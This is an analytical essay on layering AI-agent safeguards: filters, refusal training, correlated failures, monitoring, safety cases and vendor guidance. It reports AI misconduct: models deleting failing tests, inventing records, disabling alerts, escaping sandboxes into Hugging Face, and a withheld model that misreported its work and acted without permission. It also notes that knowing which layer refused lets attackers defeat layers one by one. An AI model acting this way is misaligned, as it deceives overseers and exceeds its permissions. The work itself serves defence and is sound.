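### A filter is another model's disposition

A learned filter's decisions come from trained weights, just as a model's refusals do, so an attacker may still find inputs that get past the filter even if its miss rate in tests is low. Adaptive attackers defeated all four learned filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

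Filters have practical advantages over refusal training. A filter performs only one task, so developers don't have to balance its caution against helpfulness in conversation. An operator can change its threshold quickly, and a developer can retrain it for a new danger without altering the model that customers are used to. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger filters and more training data gave better resistance, so a developer can improve a filter somewhat by spending more on it.

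Learned filters suit some dangers better than others. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whoever asks for them, so a filter can learn to recognise them from the text alone. But whether an assistant may send a contract depends on who asked for it, so a filter must also read the conversation and determine whose instructions count. The assistant was trained to make the same judgement and reads the same conversation, so a stranger's message that misleads one model could also mislead the other.

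### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the mail assistant has three layers of protection: its own training, a filter on incoming mail and a filter on outgoing actions. Each misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 0.0125%, one attack in 8,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have one cause that defeats all three, such as a language that none of the models handles well. That cause alone lets through a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%. The remaining misses add less than 0.01%, so about one attack in 200 succeeds, some forty times more than before.

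For $n$ layers that each miss a share $q$ of attacks, the general formula is

$$P \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^n$$

The common-cause fraction $\beta$ is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause affecting all the layers at once. Reliability engineers, who call it the beta factor, developed it in the 1970s for nuclear plant safety systems. Three backup pumps seldom wear out on the same day, but a flood in the pump room or a mistake in the maintenance manual that every technician follows can stop them all.

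Adding layers shrinks only the second term. With $\beta$ at 10%, ten layers would let through 0.5% of attacks, about the same as three layers. Halving $\beta$ would halve that share.

Layers can fail together even without a shared fault, simply because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that a layer misses attack $x$, and suppose the layers are equally good and decide separately. The share of attacks that passes all three is the average of $q(x)^3$, which is always at least as large as the cube of the average:

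$$\mathbb{E}\left[q(x)^3\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}\left[q(x)\right]\right)^3$$

If one attack in ten is unusually good, and each of three layers misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest, then each layer misses 5% of attacks overall. But 0.69% of attacks pass all three layers, 55 times as many as would if the layers failed independently. An attacker who sends only unusually good attacks succeeds 6.9% of the time.

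### What the attacker learns from a refusal

Repeated attempts change these numbers again, depending on what the attacker sees. Suppose each of three layers gives way once in 100 tries. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about

$$100 \times 100 \times 100 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

tries on average. An attacker who is told which layer refused can solve them one at a time. About 100 tries produce something that passes the first layer. The attacker keeps that part, varies the rest until the second layer gives way and then does the same for the third, which takes about 300 tries in total. This assumes that a change made for one layer doesn't undo the success against another. When it sometimes does, the number is higher.

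With a limit of 1,000 tries per account, the blind attacker has a 0.1% chance of success and the informed one a 99.7% chance, so it is worth hiding which layer responded. This takes some effort, because a refusal in the model's own words looks different from a fixed error message, and an answer that breaks off midway shows that the input got through. An operator can send the same message for every block, but can't easily hide when a visible answer stops.

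In Anthropic's demo, an automatic grader helped attackers by telling them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a product it could investigate users who kept triggering them. The stranger who emails the mail assistant is closer to the blind attacker and sees only whether the contract arrives. But a stranger who buys a copy of the product may be able to see which layer stopped each attempt.

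### Programs written separately

Engineers trust duplicate hardware because physical wear is mostly random. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't directly apply to software, which fails because of design faults. Running two copies of a program doesn't help if both contain the same fault. Some engineers therefore proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same job and using the majority output.

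*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

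The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all of them.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a line. The specification was clear on these points. Experience didn't prevent such mistakes, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of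 a problem may be harder for everyone, which is the effect that $q(x)$ describes.

Supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment involved. In the original study, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence in the reliability calculations, but they allowed that several versions may still be better than one and that the result might not carry over to other programs.

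### Errors that language models share

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers use similar designs and much of the same text from the internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern extends to filters, buying the best filter from each of two companies may give less variety than a buyer would expect.

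More recent papers also find that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

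These studies bear only indirectly on filters. A filter has just two possible verdicts, so two filters that both miss an attack always give the same verdict, and the relevant measure is how often they miss the same attack. Filter verdicts also aren't usually combined by majority vote. If any layer can block an attack, the attack succeeds only when every layer misses it. The closest figure in the Colombian study is the 1.6% of questions that all 15 models got wrong. Though small, this is far higher than the rate of about one in 33,000 expected from 15 independent models that were each wrong half the time.

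Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ranked about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by the scores that different filters gave them. The rankings from the probe and an external filter were less alike than the rankings from two external filters. Combining the probe with the external filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two external filters, although one of those two was small and fairly weak. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Still, the probe probably responds to something that the other filters miss, even though all of them learned from the same kind of examples.

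Sharma and colleagues show that imperfect layers can add a lot of protection. On a sample of prompts from their bounty programme, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its safety training, 2% with an input filter and 0.5% with both input and output filters. The input filter stopped six out of seven attacks that got past the training, and the output filter stopped three quarters of the rest. The paper gives no figure for the output filter alone, so we can't tell from these results how strongly the two filters' failures are correlated.

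### Training methods that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. They judge whether each of seven methods would fail under each of seven conditions.

Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already train models. One uses feedback from people, another uses feedback from a model, and in the third a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai conclude that all three would fail under almost the same conditions. None would reliably work if models learned early to pretend to be well behaved, if checking an answer were about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. Using all three together would therefore protect much less than using three methods that fail under different conditions.

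Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Dung and Mai think this could expose a model that is pretending, but it fails if the two models collude. Representation engineering changes the activations linked to a concept such as honesty. It doesn't need a second model, so it avoids the risk of collusion, but a model that learned early on to deceive might fool it. Both still depend on training that generalises safely, as do all but one of the seven methods.

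This argument is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They chose the seven conditions themselves, nobody has measured the overlaps, and their table and text are inconsistent in places. For example, they mark one method as free of the risk of deception in the table but write in the text that it may be prone to it. Their claim about the three common methods is still plausible, because those methods use similar signals to adjust the same model.

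### Pairings with different causes of failure

Two safeguards complement each other well when what defeats one has no effect on the other. An attacker gets past a model's training, or a learned filter, by finding the right text, but that text doesn't add an address to a list of approved recipients enforced by software outside the model. Such software fails for other reasons given in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, including a bad policy or a way around the check.

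The table applies this to some pairs of safeguards.

| Pair | What defeats only one of them | What defeats both |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training and a text filter | A wording that one of the two models happens to recognise | A kind of attack missing from the training of both |
| External filter and probe | A signal that only one of them picks up | An omission in the constitution behind their examples |
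| Safety training and a recipient list | A persuasive email, or a wrong entry on the list | A message from a listed account that the attacker has taken over |
| Recipient list and user approval | A wrong entry, or a careless click | A request to send the file to the wrong colleague, whose address is listed |
| Virtual machine and network rules | A flaw in one of them | A shared service that both rely on |

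The third pair is probably the best choice for the mail assistant, because its two parts have the least in common. CaMeL combines its policies with the separation of two models for a similar reason. But a company can easily introduce a common cause of failure by accident. If a language model writes the recipient list from recent emails, the stranger's text can influence both the list and the assistant. One decision by the operator can also remove several layers at once, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face incident.

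A highly capable model can itself be a common cause of failure in technically unrelated safeguards. If it starts to pursue something outside its task, its training has already failed, and its capabilities may then help it find a flaw in the sandbox.

Giving two safeguards different causes of failure also helps only if an attack has to get past both. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory, tools and the links between agents, and claims to prove that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming mail cannot detect a malicious tool that the company installed itself. If three safeguards each cover a separate route, an attack on any one route faces only one safeguard, so multiplying their failure rates does not give the attack's chance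 of success. However, the claimed proof covers only attacks confined to one layer. An instruction hidden in an agent's memory has to cause an action before it does harm, and a check on that action can still stop it.

### What layering costs

Each layer can hide faults in the others. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. Investigators found that the output filter had correctly flagged the answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Tests of the filter alone would not have revealed this. A layer that works can also hide a fault in another. If a company's filter removes every malicious email before its AI assistant reads it, nobody notices when an update makes the assistant more likely to follow instructions in such emails, and the company finds out only when the filter fails.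 The company can find such faults earlier by testing each layer with the others switched off, in an environment where an attack can do no harm.

More layers also mean more software. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because there are more components to fail. Each filter that can block a message also adds false alarms. Three filters that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless messages will together stop up to 3%, and the user may look for ways around them.

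Anthropic keeps false alarms down by having the probe refer suspicious exchanges to the second filter instead of blocking them. This saves a lot of computing, but it isn't defence in depth, because an attack that the probe fails to flag never reaches the second filter. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it flags over a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

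The most serious drawback of stacking layers may be overconfidence. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to accept less reliable programs because a vote among them would correct their errors, including one to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. A company might likewise tolerate a weak model because it has a filter, and a weak filter because it has a sandbox.

This mistake is tempting because it saves a lot of testing. By the $3/n$ rule, 60 tests without a failure support a miss rate of at most 5% for one layer. Testing three layers this way takes 180 tests, and multiplying the results gives a combined miss rate of at most 0.0125%. But the multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, which those tests haven't examined. To show the combined rate directly, the company would need 24,000 tests of the whole system without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification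 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that for extremely reliable systems, no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence. The company could feasibly run 24,000 tests on the mail assistant, but they would still cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

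## What is left to the model's judgement, and how developers divide the work

Recipient lists, sandboxes and information-flow labels can stop actions that someone forbade in advance, but they do little about harm that involves no forbidden action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this limit. It covers an agent's "action boundary", the interfaces through which the agent reaches files, networks and other protected resources, and leaves out false statements, deception and a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

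### Four harms that permissions do not prevent

Suppose the mail assistant's user asks whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine. The answer breaks no access rule, because it goes only to the user, who is entitled to read it, but if it is wrong and the user follows it, the answer alone causes harm. A headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* mentions a lawsuit over claims that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication. The user's protections are the model's training, possibly a learned filter on its answers, and a doctor if the user asks one. Filtering these answers is harder than filtering answers about nerve agents, because the right advice depends on the patient.

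An agent can also harm its user through actions it has permission to take. A coding agent needs write access to a project's tests because its work includes adding and repairing them. The same access lets it delete a test that its own code fails. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes similar behaviour. The company gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to search for ways another model might misbehave. These agents found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress, and models that invented records to replace lost data without telling the user.

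A company could forbid the agent from changing the tests, but the agent would then be much less useful. The company can instead keep backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach and have a person review each change. Backups make a deletion reversible, but they don't help with an invented record until somebody notices it.

Ambiguous requests cause a different problem. OpenAI reports that an agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to include notifications from a monitoring system. A fixed rule could have prevented this mistake by blocking the agent from changing the alerts, but it couldn't have clarified what the user meant. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise all urgent emails, where what counts as urgent depends on the user. An assistant could leave out an important message without taking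 any forbidden action. The best protection is for the model to ask the user, but it has to think of doing so.

The last case is a model whose weights run on someone else's machine. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, including a fraudster who wants help with phishing emails. The fraudster controls the program around the model and can remove any filter, monitor or off switch. Of the usual safeguards, only the model's disposition remains, because training has built its refusals into the weights. But the fraudster can also train the model further, and 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Refusal training will therefore deter casual misusers more than determined ones. The developer can't recall the weights, so its most reliable protection is to decide before release what the model should be able to do. After release, protection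 depends on other people's systems, such as the victims' spam filters and their banks' checks on unusual payments.

### The case for relying on dispositions

Most people who want to give the model's judgement more weight also want controls outside the model. Their best argument is that a model can handle situations nobody foresaw when writing the policy. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, observe that an agent's work can be too complex for traditional security rules to express. For example, a developer who asks an agent to find a bug can't list in advance which files and logs it will need to read or change. Xiang and colleagues conclude that learned models are "necessary for certain security decisions", although they would strictly limit what such a model sees and decides.

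Controls also reduce usefulness. In one test, CaMeL's policies made about half of the achievable banking tasks impossible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, suggests in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness as well as developers want, and that developers may add learned controls.

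Failure rates are falling too, as the injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed, although Opus 5.5 follows some malicious instructions more readily than its predecessors did. If the worst outcome is an embarrassing email, a company might reasonably accept a small risk rather than a control that blocks half its work.

Finally, organisations already trust people without guarantees. A law firm gives a new assistant access to client files after an interview and a few references, and no rule covers every email the assistant will send. If the firm accepts that risk, it seems odd to demand mathematical guarantees from software that makes fewer mistakes.

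The comparison with employees is useful but incomplete. Firms restrict even trusted staff, for example by requiring two signatures on large payments, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. A con artist has to deceive each employee separately, but a message that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy, and an attacker may be able to practise on a copy first. People also tend to hesitate when something looks wrong. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, say an agent that sees a warning won't stop to reconsider, so they recommend software that suspends it automatically.

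### Where the reply falls short

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* has two objections to using defences in the model as the only security boundary.

First, intent is ambiguous because the meaning of a request in ordinary language depends on context. If the model's interpretation is the only thing that authorises an action, a misreading authorises the wrong one. With an explicit policy, the limits are at least written down separately from the model's interpretation.

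The paper's other objection is that behaviour is fragile. A model may act differently when it runs the same task again. Removing the randomness doesn't fix this, because an attacker can still change the input until the model does something forbidden. Adding a second model as a guard may not be enough either. The paper cites work in which researchers optimised attacks against the model and the guard separately, then combined them to get past both.

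These objections are convincing against relying on training alone to protect a company's contracts folder. They are less convincing about how to handle ambiguity, because whoever writes the policy also has to interpret the request. A "no Slack messages" rule is as unclear about security alerts as the user's instruction was. The policy's author has more time to think and colleagues who can check the answer, but still has to work out what the user wanted.

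A reference monitor protects against fragile model behaviour only when a policy forbids the action. If a coding agent may edit tests, the monitor will check the deletion of a test and allow it, so the user is relying on the same variable behaviour that the paper warns about. The monitor has nothing to check when the harm is a bad answer. If a model writes the policy, its variability also affects the rules, which is why the paper lists the validation of model-written policies as unsolved.

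### How OpenAI shifts the weight

OpenAI's November 2026 post on managing risk describes four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI weights them differently across three stages. During research, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important when employees start using the model for practical work, and later when customers do. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

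OpenAI makes this change partly because it knows more about a model by the time it is ready for release, and partly because an agent that works on a customer's computer needs access to the customer's files. The company therefore relies more on the model's disposition at the stage where a failure can do more damage. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the safety review predicts the model's behaviour at the next stage.

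Testing before deployment doesn't always predict well how a model will behave in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that the evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Starting with limited internal use helped, because employees encountered these failures before customers did.

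Monitoring covers some of the gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token. If they flag something, automated investigators examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, and alert people if necessary. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

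OpenAI tested the system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. During the September escape, it flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These times are encouraging for an intrusion that takes hours or days. But the replay can't show how people would have responded, and in June OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after a real alert. For the mail assistant, even 15 minutes is too slow, because a stranger can download the contract in seconds.

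Monitoring also depends partly on the disposition it is meant to check. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and measures it before deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a related precaution of hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway.

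### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not let a model reach the internet", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Regulators and engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the same rigour hard to achieve.

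The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and add rules for the people involved. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that once the safety case is complete, another team member must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. This rule would have helped with an ignored alert, but not with the one in June, which staff did investigate.

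A safety case for a model can rest on containment or on trustworthiness. One way to see the difference is to divide the risk of a single run into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

An attempt is any harmful action that the model starts, whether because of an attack, a mistake or a goal of its own. If a model makes an attempt in one of every 1,000 runs, and controls stop 99% of attempts, one run in 100,000 ends in harm.

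A developer who argues from containment accepts that the model might always try to cause harm, and claims that its attempts will fail. For the mail assistant, the developer would show that all outgoing mail passes through one server, that the server rejects unlisted recipients and that the assistant can't edit the list. A developer who argues from trustworthiness accepts that the model could succeed, and claims that it will hardly ever try. This is almost the only argument available for the first harm described above, bad medical advice, because there is little to stop a convincing but false answer from reaching the user once the model has written it.

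Evidence that containment works can depend on the disposition of the model used to test it. OpenAI has models attack its own sandboxes, but these tests measure the chance of a successful attack only if the models do their best. A model that held back would make the sandbox look stronger than it is.

An assessment that began in November 2026 shows what an argument from trustworthiness looks like. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that a team of six from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine four claims:

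- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

A clean record in internal use means little unless monitors would have detected an attempt, so the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. The second holds only for the attacks that the testers tried. Evidence about training incentives is valuable because it doesn't rely on the finished model's good behaviour, which a deceptive model could fake. But the argument would not account for an incentive that nobody noticed.

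Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

OpenAI also collects evidence by comparing tests with real use. One of its studies found that models which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but they did not give accurate absolute rates, which a safety case usually needs.

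The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI relies most on alignment during deployment, but it covers those stages with safety reviews rather than these guidelines.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

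Both faults would have weakened other safeguards. A user who reviews an agent's work usually starts from the agent's own account, and if that account is false, the user may miss the step that most needs checking. A developer can require confirmation for actions it knows to be risky, but relies on the model to stop and ask about the rest. OpenAI could have released the model with tighter permissions, which would have made it somewhat less useful. Instead, it withheld the model and hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests it thinks later training can correct the faults.

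The decision shows that a model's disposition can delay a commercially important release. It is weaker evidence of how strict OpenAI's standard is. Jain compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, which itself completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulation. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. A company with no theory of AI safety might withhold an unreliable product for the same reason.

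### Fixed rules and learned judges in Gemini

Google divides the work differently, alternating learned and fixed safeguards within a single task. Its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a user who asks Gemini why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini has to read old emails, open the utility company's website and write scripts to analyse the statements. One of the emails might contain hidden instructions to send private details to an outside link.

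| Safeguard | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Fixed | Runs browsing and code in a small virtual machine |
| Classifiers | Learned | Scan emails, files and web pages before the planning model reads them |
| Checks in the model | Learned | Help it treat outside text as information |
| Link rules | Fixed | Restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send data to |
| Policy Guardian | Both | Lets routine commands through by rule and sends doubtful ones to a language model |
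| Action Safety Agent | Probably learned | Compares an action with the request and earlier steps, and asks the user about important ones |
| Browser handover | The user | Lets the user sign in to a website directly |

Google says it uses fixed link rules because no detector catches every injection. A rule can work here because the dangerous action, sending data to an unapproved address, looks much the same whatever the email says. Whether a shell command is reasonable depends more on the task, so Google has a language model check doubtful commands against the user's request and the session history. That history may include text from outsiders. Xiang and colleagues warn against letting a judge read such text, because an attacker can use it to manipulate the verdict.

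The Action Safety Agent can ask for confirmation even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for a website. This covers actions that the user didn't have in mind when granting permission. But whether the user is asked to confirm an action probably depends on a learned judgement. If the agent underestimates the importance of a payment, the user may never see a prompt. Asking about every action would avoid that mistake, but people who see too many prompts stop reading them, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

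Google says it tested all the layers together by planting instructions in documents, emails and web pages. It gives no success rates, so an outsider can't tell how much each layer contributes.

### Advice to companies that use agents

Rittenhouse and Johnson, writing with three colleagues from AWS, argue for fixed controls more bluntly than Google or OpenAI do: "The model is never the control." Their most important recommendation is to deny every tool call by default. A policy engine, acting as a reference monitor, lets a call through only if a rule allows it. They also recommend limiting what an agent can retrieve to what its user could open in the normal application, and removing everything else before it reaches the model.

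Taken literally, "never" goes further than the rest of AWS's advice. AWS would let low-impact actions run without human review if confidence is high, and a confidence score will often come from a model. High-impact actions go to a person whatever the score. The scheme therefore keeps learned judgement out of the most dangerous decisions but allows it in some others. AWS also sells security products, so it has an interest in companies buying more controls, though that doesn't make its advice wrong.

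The Frontier Model Forum, which is less absolute, advises against relying on detection alone and values fixed limits that no text in the context can override, but it also recommends training and classifiers. Like the British NCSC, it wants safeguards outside the model. It also warns that confirmation prompts can give a false impression of oversight if users click through them.

Both documents single out agents that have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination the Forum calls the "lethal trifecta". The mail assistant has all three. The Forum suggests removing at least one in higher-risk uses, for example by letting the assistant read only trusted senders' messages or write only to approved recipients. Restricting recipients is probably easier for a law firm, since potential clients are strangers when they first write.

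The tone differs partly because the advice is for different readers. The Forum addresses developers, who can change how a model behaves, as well as the companies that deploy their models. Rittenhouse and Johnson address companies that already have agents running or in development. Many of these companies buy a model they can't retrain, and the supplier may replace it with a version that behaves differently, so they have good reason to set permissions as if the model might do anything. They still have to choose a model carefully, because denying tool calls by default doesn't protect a user who asks about medication and gets a dangerous answer.
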